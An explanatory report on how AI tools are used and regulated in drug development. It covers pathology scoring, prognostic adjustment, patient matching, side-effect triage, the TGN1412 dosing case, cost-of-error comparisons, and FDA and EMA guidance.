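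When PathAI ran the tool repeatedly on the same images, it gave the same scores every time. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, a paper on the tool's development, reports the same result. When three sites scanned the same glass slides, the scores matched in 85 to 91% of comparisons, depending on the feature, and only ballooning clearly exceeded the study's 85% target. Two pathologists agree much less often, but the choice of scanning laboratory can still change a patient's score.

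Many MASH trials enrol patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, and the tool was particularly unreliable at the boundaries of these stages. Pathologists using AIM-NASH recognised 9.3 percentage points more of the patients in these stages than unaided readers did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of the patients outside them. A sponsor using the tool would probably fill its trial faster but also admit more patients whom the expert panel would have excluded.

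Early disease was rare in the data, and only 0.9% of the validation cases had no fibrosis. The study did not meet its margin when it compared stages 0 and 1 with the rest. All the validation data came from the United States. The European agency also noticed that a trial could have AI scores for most slides and purely human scores for the rejected ones, and advised sponsors to check whether this mix changes the drug's apparent effect.

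### When the AI and the pathologists give different trial results

The phase 2 trial WAYFIND shows how much the choice of reader can matter. It enrolled 457 patients with MASH cirrhosis and tested semaglutide combined with cilofexor and firsocostat. After 72 weeks, pathologists found that fibrosis had improved without the disease worsening in 13.7% of patients on the combination and 8.3% on placebo, according to ConsultantLive's *WAYFIND*. The trial missed its primary endpoint, with a p-value of 0.2289, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five.

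PathAI's analysis gave 21.0% and 6.0%, with a p-value of 0.0011.

PathAI's *A New Path Forward* concludes that the WAYFIND trial would have met its endpoint if it had used the company's AI tool from the start. PathAI made this claim about its own product after the trial had failed on its planned measure. A second measure gives a drug another chance to succeed, so the AI result would be stronger evidence if the investigators had chosen the AI-based measure as the primary one in advance.

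The claim could be right, though. If pathologists misread slides at random, they will see improvement in some untreated patients who didn't improve and miss it in some treated patients who did. Both errors narrow the gap between the groups. The AI reading showed more improvement in the treated group and less in the untreated group, as a less noisy measure would, but a measure with some unknown bias could have done the same.

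The European Medicines Agency reviewed five earlier trials in which the AI, AIM-NASH, had rescored the biopsies without a pathologist. In a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, now an approved MASH drug, the AI's scores and those of both human readers showed a significant benefit. In a trial of pegbelfermin, only the AI's scores showed one. In a semaglutide trial, the lower doses looked less effective when the AI scored the biopsies. Because the differences went in both directions, the agency saw no reason to suspect a systematic bias.

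To tell which WAYFIND result is right, one needs to know what happened to the patients; more slide readings can't settle it. The paper on AIM-MASH's development reports some evidence of this kind. The tool's continuous scores predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis survived without their disease progressing, but trial endpoints are determined by whole-number stages, which are coarser.

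All these results come from slides that the researchers already had. After the FDA's decision, PathAI still described use in new trials as a plan that qualification had made possible. AIM-NASH is cleared for use and well tested on past trials, but there is little public evidence so far of how pathologists treat its scores when a live trial depends on them.

### PROCOVA and the number of participants

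Prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA) uses a prediction of what will happen to a patient, whereas AIM-NASH scores what has already happened in the patient's liver. Unlearn.AI developed PROCOVA, and the European Medicines Agency qualified it in 2022 for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a memory test score.

The sponsor starts with a model trained on the records of past patients. The input is what investigators know about each participant before treatment, for example age, weight and early test results. The output is a single number for each person, the prognostic score, which predicts how that person would do on the control treatment. The statisticians then include this score when they compare the two groups:

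outcome = a + b × treatment + c × prognostic score + unexplained variation

Here *treatment* is 1 for people who received the drug and 0 for the others, so *b* is the drug's estimated effect. The value of *c* shows how closely the predictions track the actual outcomes.

The benefit comes from the last term. People in a trial differ for many reasons unrelated to the drug, and these differences make its effect harder to see. If the prognostic score has a correlation of *r* with the outcome, it accounts for a share *r*² of the variation. The share that remains is 1 − *r*². Because the number of participants a trial needs is proportional to the unexplained variation, the new requirement is approximately:

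participants needed = original number × (1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, so a trial that needed 400 people now needs 300. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the number only to 364, while a correlation of 0.7 lowers it to 204. Many trials already adjust for simple things like the patient's score at the start, so the saving has to be measured against that adjustment.

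When statisticians at the sponsor write the protocol, they then decide how many people to enrol. To do this, they must guess the correlation in a trial that has not happened yet. Nobody reviews the individual predictions, and reviewing them would be of little use.

Randomisation makes it fairly safe to include unreviewed predictions in the analysis used to decide whether a drug works. Suppose the model predicts that people will lose six points on a memory test when they would really lose four. Because chance determined who received the drug, the model overestimates the decline by the same amount, on average, in both groups, and the error cancels when the statisticians compare them. If the predictions are pure noise, *c* will be close to zero and the predictions will have almost no effect on the analysis.

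A bad model mainly reduces statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a real effect. For example, a trial might have 80% power with 400 people, but the sponsor enrols only 300 because it expects a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, power falls to about 72%, and if the model is useless, it falls to about 68%. This makes the sponsor more likely to abandon a good drug, but not appreciably more likely to find an effect in a worthless one.

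This protection holds only if the sponsor fixes the model and the analysis before anyone sees the results, and if the score uses only information from before treatment began. A statistician who could try ten models and report the best one would sometimes find an effect by luck. The score also cannot correct a trial in which many more people drop out of one group than the other.

The protection would also disappear if the predictions replaced control patients. If everyone in the trial received a worthless drug and lost four points, and the sponsor compared them with the pessimistic model's prediction of a six-point loss, the drug would appear to have prevented a two-point loss. PROCOVA avoids this problem because it keeps a real control group, although people sometimes call both methods "digital twins".

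A smaller trial is also more likely to miss rare side effects. The formula doesn't account for this, and the adjustment doesn't correct it, since it only recovers the lost precision about whether the drug works. If half of the 400 participants receive the drug, a side effect that affects one person in a hundred has an 87% chance of appearing at least once. With 300 participants, again with half receiving the drug, the chance is 78%.

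### Choosing sites and finding patients

Sponsors also use AI models to help choose which hospitals will run a trial. A model typically takes each hospital's record in earlier trials, the number of suitable patients nearby and the trials already competing for them. It then ranks the sites or forecasts how many patients each will enrol per month. The sponsor's operations team decides which sites to open.

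Most performance claims for these tools come from companies that sell them or advise on them, and the claims are hard to check. A sponsor can compare an enrolment forecast with the number of patients who eventually joined, but it never learns how many would have joined at the sites it turned down. If the top-ranked sites do well, this might be because the model identified them or because they were large, experienced sites that anyone would have picked. To find out, a sponsor could let staff choose some sites without the model and compare the two groups.

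Matching patients to trials is easier to test. In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*, Unlu, Varugheese and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,476 potentially suitable patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a heart failure trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. In the AI group, a language model read the medical notes and judged whether each patient met the criteria, and staff checked the patients it selected before contacting them.

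The AI-assisted process found 458 eligible patients and led to 35 enrolments, compared with 284 and 19 for manual screening. Enrolment almost doubled, but few people enrolled and the result comes from one trial in one hospital group. Part of the advantage was probably speed, since a model can read every file while staff are still working through a queue.

As with the ranked list of molecules, staff check only the patients the model selects, so an eligible patient it passes over probably never hears about the trial. An earlier evaluation by members of the same group (2024) found that the model recognised 92.3% of eligible patients and study staff recognised 90.1%. The model therefore missed about one in thirteen eligible patients in that evaluation, slightly fewer than the staff did.

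If the model does worse with short or disorganised notes, it will tend to miss patients who rarely see a doctor, and the trial will contain fewer of them. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this. A team could check for this by having staff read a random sample of the rejected files.

### Sorting reports of side effects

After a drug goes on sale, its manufacturer may receive thousands of reports of possible side effects from doctors, patients and medical journals. For each report, someone has to extract the basic facts, check for duplicates, assign a standard medical term and judge how urgent it is. A physician may then assess whether the drug was the cause. Later, statisticians search the whole database for signals, which are patterns that suggest a previously unknown harm.

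AI can take over part of any of these steps. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre maintains the World Health Organization's database of side-effect reports, and its podcast, Drug Safety Matters, describes AI as already embedded in drug safety work, from case processing to signal detection. These systems are deployed, but outsiders can't easily give a reliable error rate for them, because a figure from one company's old reports may not hold for another drug, another language or next year's reports.

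In triage, an AI system takes the text of a report and usually outputs a category or an urgency score, which is used to decide who reads the report and how soon. US rules give companies 15 days to send the FDA a report of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, so if a report goes to the wrong queue, the company can miss a legal deadline as well as a medical problem.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure. Suppose a company receives 100,000 reports a year and 5,000 are urgent. A model that catches 98% of the urgent reports and correctly sets aside 90% of the others is right 90.4% of the time. It misses 100 urgent reports and sends 9,500 unnecessary ones to the physicians. A useless model that labeled every report non-urgent would be right 95% of the time. A company therefore needs to know how many urgent reports its system misses, and it can only find out if somebody reads a sample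 of the reports the system set aside.

Causality is even harder to judge because a laboratory test rarely proves that a drug caused a patient's liver failure. Developers therefore usually compare a model's answers with physicians' answers. A score of 90% means that the model agreed with the physicians in 90% of cases, including some that the physicians may have judged wrongly. The reviewing physician's role in the assessment depends on whether the form already contains the model's answer when she opens it.

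Errors in the early steps can affect later decisions without anyone noticing. Suppose four patients develop liver failure, and the system files two of the cases under milder terms such as "abnormal liver test". The statistical search finds two cases instead of four and may not raise an alarm. Wrongly merging two patients as duplicates would have a similar effect. The physician who later reviews the list of signals can't correct either mistake if the signal isn't on it.

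The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which has long written guidance on drug safety, has published advice on these uses from an international working group. The group first met in May 2022, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, and released its report on 4 December 2025.

CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* compares AI with a medicine and argues that users need to know its approved indications, dosing, side effects, warnings and precautions. The comparison works quite well for triage. The indication might be English-language reports about one class of drugs, and the side effects would be the system's known errors, such as overlooking urgent reports from patients who describe symptoms in everyday words. A warning could rule out using the system for a newly approved drug whose risks do not appear in the training data.

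CIOMS also recommends a risk-based approach, with more human oversight where an error could do more harm. By this standard, a tool that suggests a medical term for a mild rash could run with occasional spot checks, but one that decides whether a physician sees a report of liver failure would need much closer supervision.

### How far each use has moved towards decision

The same label, "decision support", would probably appear in the documentation for all of these systems. What the AI settles in practice differs considerably:

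| Use | What the AI output settles | What people still decide | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-NASH | The score, if the pathologist differs by one point | Whether the slide is usable, and what to do about larger differences | Qualified in the EU and US, tested on slides from completed trials |
| PROCOVA | How much variation the analysis can explain | Which model to use and how many people to enrol | Qualified in the EU, with errors limited by randomisation |
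| Site selection | Which hospitals reach the shortlist | Which of them to open | In commercial use, mostly company claims |
| Patient matching | Which patients staff never consider | Whether a selected patient qualifies | One randomised comparison in one hospital group |
| Safety triage | Which reports wait or receive no further attention | Whether the drug was the cause, if a physician reads the report | Deployed, with error rates that outsiders can't easily check |

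Safety triage can go furthest toward replacing human decisions, since a low score may close a case automatically. Patient matching similarly excludes people without a staff check, but staff do check the patients it selects, so for them it is decision support. Site selection is still mainly decision support, at least where the operations team looks beyond the top-ranked sites.

PROCOVA has the least human review of individual outputs, but it is probably the easiest to defend, because a control group and random assignment limit the harm from a bad prediction even if everybody trusts the model too much. With AIM-NASH, an expert looks at every slide, but how much protection that review gives depends on what the expert is allowed to change.

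A sponsor could measure how much its own AI systems steer decisions by recording how often a person disagrees with the AI and how often the disagreement changes what happens next. In the AIM-NASH validation study, pathologists differed from the tool by one point in at least 15% of cases for every feature, and under the accepted workflow none of those differences changed the score.

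## Why does a wrong decision usually cost more than a wrong draft?

A regulatory writer who finds a wrong figure in an AI draft can correct it before anyone acts on it. If a sponsor chooses the wrong dose for a trial, volunteers may have taken the drug before anyone notices. The AI may be wrong equally often in both cases, but the cases differ in whether people catch the error in time and what happens if they don't.

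### The average loss per output

When an AI output is wrong, either someone catches the error and the company pays to correct it, or everyone misses it and somebody suffers the harm. The average loss per output is therefore:

expected loss = chance of an error × [(chance of catching it × cost of correcting it) + (chance of missing it × cost of the harm)]

In this example with invented numbers, an AI tool drafts part of a trial application and makes an error 5% of the time. Reviewers catch 90% of these errors, and each correction costs $2,000. Each error they miss costs $50,000, perhaps because the regulator asks questions and the team has to redo the section.

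0.05 × [(0.9 × $2,000) + (0.1 × $50,000)] = $340

Now suppose an AI recommendation determines which molecule goes into a phase 2 trial. It is also wrong 5% of the time, but people catch only half of these errors. A wrong choice costs $20,000 if someone catches it and $20 million if nobody does.

0.05 × [(0.5 × $20,000) + (0.5 × $20,000,000)] = $500,500

The average loss from a wrong decision is about 1,500 times the loss from a wrong draft, mostly because a missed error costs much more in a decision. If people caught 90% of wrong decisions, as they do with wrong drafts, the average loss would still be about $101,000. Even if they caught every one, it would be $1,000, three times the loss from a wrong draft.

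A company's own experience may not reflect these averages. In the example, one decision in 40 leads to the $20 million loss, and the others cost little or nothing. After 20 such decisions, the company has a 60% chance of having avoided the large loss, in which case it may conclude that its system is safe. The formula also gives the loss per output, so a company that produces 1,500 drafts for every decision would lose about as much on drafts as on decisions.

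### What trials cost and how often drugs fail

The $20 million is invented but realistic. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, used data from thousands of trial contracts to estimate what a sponsor spends on one drug in each phase, in 2018 dollars:

| Phase | Average spending per drug | Average duration | Drugs that move on |
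|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | $7.1 million | 28 months | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | $21.0 million | 34 months | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | $89.3 million | 38 months | 65.5% |

Published median cost estimates for a single phase 3 trial range from $19 million to $200 million, according to the literature review in *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations*. Accounts of actual costs are rare, but *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* puts the cost of one pivotal tuberculosis trial at €34 million. A sponsor can also add its drug to a platform trial, which tests several drugs under one protocol. Adding a drug to the HEALEY trial for the nerve disease ALS costs about $21.2 million for 160 participants, according to *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials*.

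Counting failed drugs roughly triples the estimated cost of developing a successful one, from $172.7 million to $515.8 million, excluding the cost of capital (Sertkaya and colleagues). Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) included both failures and the cost of capital in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, and estimated a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. The mean is higher because a few drugs are very expensive.

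More recent pass rates are lower. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* reports that 47% of drugs passed phase 1 between 2014 and 2023, 28% passed phase 2 and 55% passed phase 3. A drug entering phase 1 has a 6.7% chance of approval. These figures come from an industry database, and *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warns that such databases may not represent all drugs fairly.

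A decision is wrong only if the evidence available at the time, properly read, pointed to a different choice. If a drug has a one in three chance of passing phase 2, starting the trial can be a good decision even if the drug then fails.

So many drugs fail for ordinary reasons that failures caused by an AI system are hard to notice. Suppose a tool that selects molecules lowers the phase 2 pass rate from 36% to 26%. By the usual statistical formula, a company would need results from about 330 drugs chosen with the tool and 330 chosen without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most companies will never run that many phase 2 programmes.

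### Where the extra cost comes from

A decision usually has fewer checks after it than a draft does. A writer, a specialist and a manager may all review a draft before anyone acts on it. Once the manager has chosen a molecule, the next real check may be the trial itself, which is thorough but takes almost three years.

Other people build on a wrong decision until someone notices it. For example, a team might pick too low a dose after phase 1. If a colleague notices before phase 2 starts, the team redoes an analysis. If the sponsor notices only at the end of phase 2, it has spent about $21 million testing the wrong dose, and by the end of phase 3 the total is about $110 million. The spending grows even if nobody makes another mistake, because each team takes the dose from the previous one.

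Some steps also can't be undone. A sponsor can rewrite a protocol, but it can't remove a drug from a volunteer's body or give a patient back the year she spent on a treatment that didn't work.

One AI system can also repeat the same error across many trials. Suppose 20 teams each have a 5% chance of choosing a wrong dose. If they work independently, on average, one will choose the wrong dose, and it is practically impossible that all 20 will. If they all rely on one system that has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, usually none will choose the wrong dose, but occasionally all 20 will, which would cost $400 million at $20 million each. The average loss is the same in both cases, so the expected-loss formula doesn't capture the difference.

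A shared error is also harder to notice, because no team's result looks odd beside the others. In BioCentury's *The War of the Claudes is coming for the rooms* (2026), Craig Rayner, who heads a company that develops AI tools for these decisions, similarly warns about everyone trusting the same blind spot. But the developers of a shared system can correct a known flaw for every team at once.

### Errors that leave no trace

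An AI system's wrong rejections are harder to notice than its wrong recommendations, because nobody follows up on what it rejects. This is also true of the ranked list of molecules and the patient-matching tool.

*Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes HINT, a model that predicts whether a trial will succeed. For phase 2 trials, it had an F1 score of 0.620, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often the model is right when it predicts a success and how many of the real successes it finds. Developers can calculate it for past trials because their outcomes are known. But a sponsor that cancels a trial because the model predicts failure will never find out whether the drug would have worked. Its later records will contain only the drugs it kept, so a model trained on them can't learn from the ones the sponsor wrongly rejected.

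Occasionally someone revives a rejected drug. Rayner worked on moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness that industry had abandoned because it had no commercial future. A small Melbourne non-profit licensed it in 2014 and eventually won FDA approval. The companies may have read the science correctly, but the case shows that a useful drug can remain unfinished for years without anyone counting it as a loss.

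The loss can be large. Deloitte's *Measuring the return from pharmaceutical innovation* (2026) puts average forecast peak sales at $598 million per late-stage drug at the largest companies. An early molecule is worth only a fraction of that because most fail. A sponsor's accounts also leave out the harm to patients who go without a treatment.

### TGN1412 and the starting dose

The March 2006 London trial of the antibody TGN1412 involved no AI, but it shows how a wrong dose can get past several groups of reviewers. The company TeGenero hoped the antibody would treat autoimmune diseases and a type of blood cancer. TGN1412 attached to CD28, a receptor on immune cells called T cells, and activated the cells without the other signal they normally need.

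Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for an industry taskforce, reconstructs how TeGenero arrived at the starting dose:

1. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight without apparent harm.
2. Converted for differences in body surface, this corresponded to 16 mg/kg in a person.
3. A standard tenfold safety factor reduced the dose to 1.6 mg/kg.
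4. TeGenero raised the safety factor to 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg.

The calculation did not adjust for the possibility that the drug acted more strongly in people than in monkeys, so the dose could still be too high even though it was 500 times lower than the monkeys had received.

The UK medicines regulator approved the trial in January 2006. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the regulator's medical assessor did not question the short intervals between volunteers. A local ethics committee asked for an immunologist's opinion and received three. Only one, on TeGenero's letterhead, directly addressed the trial's design, and it described the risk of cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous surge of inflammatory molecules, as "low". The committee did not object to the plan to dose eight people within two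 hours.

On 13 March, six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo, with ten minutes between infusions. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) gives the account of the doctors who took over the men's care. About an hour after the infusion, most of the six had severe headaches, and muscle pain, fever and falling blood pressure followed. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with lung injury and kidney failure. They spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care. All survived, but Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) notes that the effects led to amputations of fingers and toes.

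The taskforce later calculated a starting dose from the lowest amount that should have any effect in a person. This is the "minimum anticipated biological effect level" in the title of Sims' presentation. One version estimates how many CD28 receptors the drug would occupy:

share of receptors occupied ≈ *C* / (*C* + *K*)

*C* is the concentration of the drug in the blood, and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of the receptors. A man weighing 70 kg received 7 mg, which gives a *C* of 18.7 nanomoles per litre, and *K* was 1.88. At that dose, the drug would occupy 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or about 91%, of the receptors. Sims considers less than 10% more appropriate for a drug that switches this receptor on. That gives a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

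A second calculation gave a dose of about 0.003 mg/kg. It used a 2003 experiment on human T cells with the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, so TeGenero could probably have done the calculation before the trial. The receptor estimate is less certain than it looks. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later reported occupancy of roughly 45% to 80% at the dose the men received, though even 45% is far above the 10% limit.

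A lower first dose would have given the investigators a chance to see a mild reaction first, though the drug would still have been dangerous at the higher doses they planned for later groups. Attarwala (2010) writes in *TGN1412* that the first volunteer already had symptoms when the sixth received his infusion. If the investigators had waited a day after the first man, the dose would still have been wrong, but probably one person would have become critically ill instead of six. The UK's official expert group later recommended dosing volunteers one after another, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*.

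### Dangerous drafts and cheap decisions

TGN1412 also shows that a document can be dangerous. Before a trial, the sponsor gives the investigators a brochure that summarises what it knows about the drug. According to Attarwala, TeGenero's brochure relied on a 100% match between the CD28 receptors of monkeys and humans but cited no source for it. Later reviewers reported differences of up to 4% in the part of the receptor that mattered. The supposed match was a reason to trust the monkey studies, which were the basis for the starting dose.

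Rayner says AI can now draft a 90-page brochure in the time it takes to drink a coffee, and he doubts that anyone can properly review that much fluent text that fast. He has a commercial interest in other ways of working, but the worry seems reasonable. A dosing instruction can be even riskier than a brochure, since a nurse may act on a misplaced decimal point within minutes. Purolea's unchecked procedures were also drafts, and they governed how staff made whole batches.

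Some decisions, though, are easy to undo. If an AI system chooses the order in which a laboratory tests 20 molecules, and the laboratory will test all of them within a week, a poor order causes a delay of a few days at most. PROCOVA's wrong predictions also do limited damage, because randomisation keeps them from favouring either group.

The formula can show how much these cases overlap. The numbers are again invented, with a 5% error rate throughout:

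| Output | Errors caught | Cost if caught | Cost if missed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of laboratory tests (decision) | 95% | $500 | $5,000 | $36 |
| Section of an application (draft) | 90% | $2,000 | $50,000 | $340 |
| Dosing instruction (draft) | 90% | $2,000 | $20 million | About $100,000 |
| Molecule for phase 2 (decision) | 50% | $20,000 | $20 million | About $500,000 |

Rayner argues that wrong answers matter less in discovery because a team can often discard them before investing much. This is true of the bad molecules an AI system recommends, but not of the good ones it rejects.

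### Human error and delay

People also make serious mistakes without AI. Before a 1993 trial of the hepatitis B drug fialuridine, animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the patients would receive. The drug began to destroy patients' livers in the 13th week. According to Attarwala, seven more patients developed severe liver damage after the investigators stopped the trial. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants.

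The record is also poor outside such disasters. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, classified 83 drugs that went from rodent studies to human trials. Only three fully succeeded, meaning that regulators approved a new drug for the use the researchers had tested. Many of the other trials may have been sensible attempts, but human judgement is clearly not a very hard standard to beat.

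A wrong decision costs as much when a person makes it as when an AI system does, which is a serious objection to treating AI decisions as especially risky. If an AI system lowered the error rate in the phase 2 example from 5% to 3%, and people still caught half of the errors, a company that refused to use it would lose about $200,000 more per decision on average.

There is little evidence so far that AI improves the most expensive decisions. IQVIA (2026) reports a 75% phase 1 success rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies over the latest three-year window. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a phase 1 rate near 90% for AI-discovered molecules, compared with 40 to 65% historically, but puts their phase 2 success at about 40%, the same as for other drugs. The phase 1 rate may be high because many of these molecules act on well-understood biology,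 where safety problems are less likely. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, so a high pass rate doesn't mean more of the drugs will work.

Checking also takes time, and the delay harms patients who need the drug. A drug now takes about 100 months to get from phase 1 to a marketing application, up from about 93 in 2020, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Returns Grow Again, But Deloitte Warns Progress is ‘Fragile’*. Suppose a new drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year. If it reaches patients, each month of delay means 100 more deaths. At the start of phase 1, when its chance of approval is 6.7%, a month's delay means about seven more expected deaths.

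A check is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. If people caught 90% of wrong phase 2 decisions instead of 50%, they would save about $400,000 per decision, which could pay for weeks of expert work. Catching 95% of wrong ordinary drafts instead of 90% would save $120 per draft, enough for perhaps an hour of that work. The acceptable delay also varies. A week of extra analysis hardly affects a 34-month trial, particularly if staff do it while they prepare the sites, but a week is far too long to spend checking an urgent report of liver failure.

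### Whether to classify by tool or by consequence

The type of tool is a partial guide to risk, because people have a better chance of catching an error in a draft than one made by a system that acts on its own. But it doesn't show whether a missed error will delay work by a few days or injure six people. To judge that, a company has to look at how serious the consequences are and whether anyone can undo them. In its risk scheme for AI, the FDA also considers the consequence of a wrong decision, along with the model's influence on that decision.

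A decision that is easy to undo can still become permanent if nobody has a reason to revisit it. A rejected molecule may still be in the freezer, and staff can reopen an automatically closed safety case in a few seconds. But a company that classified the closed case as low-risk for that reason would overlook the patient whose liver is failing while the report sits in the archive.

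## What do regulators require before an AI output may support a decision?

Companies developing drugs in the United States and the European Union must follow the ordinary GxP rules whatever software they use. Neither jurisdiction has a single rule on when a company may rely on AI, but regulators have begun to advise on how to show that an AI output can be trusted. Most of that advice is still in draft.

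### What the FDA's draft guidance covers

The main US document is the FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It recommends a way for companies to establish a model's credibility, meaning evidence-backed trust in its performance for a particular context of use. The recommendations aren't binding, and the FDA explains that it uses "should" in its guidance for what it suggests but doesn't require.

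The draft applies when a model produces information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These decisions include the FDA's own rulings and what companies do to comply with its rules, for example on manufacturing or reporting side effects. The draft therefore covers a model that sorts side-effect reports, even if no FDA reviewer sees its scores.

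The FDA's guidance on AI does not cover drug discovery, so a company can use a model to reject 1,990 of 2,000 molecules without giving the FDA evidence that the model is credible. This is reasonable for patient safety, because the remaining molecules must still pass animal and human studies. It also means that no regulator checks whether the model wrongly rejected good molecules.

The draft also excludes uses that only make a company's work more efficient, such as planning staff time or writing a submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A drafting tool like AutoIND seems to qualify, but if it leaves out the check that the animals received the stated dose, and nobody notices, the omission could affect the first volunteers. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure whether the draft applies to ask early.

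### The seven steps

The FDA recommends that a company take these steps for each use of a model:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does, how people will use its output and what other evidence they will consider.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for showing that the output is credible enough for that level of risk.
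5. Carry out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

Step 4 involves most of the work. The company describes the model's inputs, outputs and design, explains why it chose that approach, and shows that the training data are relevant and reliable. It then tests the finished model on data not used in development, such as data from a different trial or hospital system, and gives a margin of uncertainty for every performance figure. The FDA may ask for very little of this information for a low-risk model, and for all of it and more for a high-risk one.

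If a person is in the loop, the FDA recommends testing how well the human and the AI perform as a team, not only how the model performs alone. PathAI did this with AIM-NASH, measuring both how well pathologists scored biopsies with the tool and how well the tool scored them alone.

At step 7, if the evidence is too weak, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously, add data, introduce controls or change the modelling approach. It can also narrow or abandon the context of use.

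The company doesn't always send its report to the FDA. In safety monitoring after approval, companies usually keep such documents themselves and show them to inspectors on request, so a triage model could be in use for years before anyone outside the company reads the evidence for it. The FDA also recommends continued monitoring of a model's performance, which can decline when new data differ from its training data.

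### Model risk in the FDA's two examples

The FDA defines model risk as a combination of model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and likelihood of harm if the decision is wrong. The FDA rates the two separately and then combines them in a matrix.

It illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory values and other characteristics, and to send low-risk participants home. Drug B is an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. The manufacturer wants to use a camera system with AI to check how full every vial is, and will still measure the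 volume in a sample from each batch.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Who can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Evidence besides the model | None | Measurements on a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because someone could have the reaction far from help | High, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
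| Model risk | High | Medium |

An excellent model and a poor one have the same model risk if people use them in the same way, so the table leaves out how accurate each model is. The risk level determines how much proof of accuracy the company needs, and that proof comes later, in step 4.

Whether Drug B's model influence should be rated low depends on which faults the sample can detect. Suppose the filling machine underfills one vial in a hundred at random. A sample of ten vials has only about a 10% chance of including a bad one. If the machine underfills the whole batch, almost any sample will reveal it. The measurements therefore protect well against a fault that affects the whole batch but poorly against scattered ones, for which the camera is almost the only check. The FDA doesn't give a sample size in its example, so a manufacturer would have to work out what its own sample can detect.

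A human check should be judged in the same way. If a physician examined each Drug A participant and formed her own view of the risk, the model's influence would fall, because the decision would also rest on her evidence. If she only read the model's score and approved it, she would add no evidence, so on a strict reading of the definition the model's influence would still be high.

### Whether the guidance was still a draft in late 2026

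The FDA's drug centre still described the document as a draft on its AI page in June 2026, as did the FDA entry in a federal guidance database in late July. There was no public sign of a final version in the autumn. A final version would still not be binding, but companies would know which recommendations the agency had kept after reading the public comments. Its timing is hard to predict because the people who led the FDA's AI work have left.

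### What the US and European regulators agree on

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles of one or two sentences each, which appear in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The regulators call for a "well-defined context of use" and for oversight in proportion to the risk. They also want companies to assess the complete system, including how people and the AI interact, and to explain its performance and limitations to users in plain language.

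The ten principles contain little about human responsibility. Developers and users must follow "ethical and human-centric values", but the principles don't specify who must make the decision or answer for it. The agencies describe the principles as a foundation for later good practice, so the omission may be intentional.

The EMA's earlier reflection paper, published in 2024, is more specific. Reflection papers set out the agency's thinking on subjects where experience is still limited. This one makes the company that applies for or holds a marketing authorisation responsible for ensuring that its models and data are fit for purpose. It distinguishes between uses with a high risk to patients and uses with a high impact on regulatory decisions, since a model may distort the evidence for approval without directly endangering anyone.

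The EMA also covers drug discovery, which the FDA leaves out. It considers the risk low at that stage, but expects more if the results become part of the evidence that regulators review. According to ECA Academy's *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, the agency concludes that companies must follow existing law and take a human-centred approach.

### Annex 22 and AI in manufacturing

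European inspectors have drafted the most detailed rules so far, though only for factories. Annex 22 would be a new part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The EMA's inspectors' group wrote it with PIC/S, an international association of manufacturing inspectorates, and the European Commission released the draft for consultation in July 2025. PIC/S's *Annex 22* contains the full six-page text.

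The draft covers critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers should use only static, deterministic models for these uses. A static model doesn't keep learning while it is in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. These properties mean that a test result continues to apply to the model, though they don't make the model correct. If a model that checks vials for cracks passes its test in March, the manufacturer knows that the same model is still running in June.

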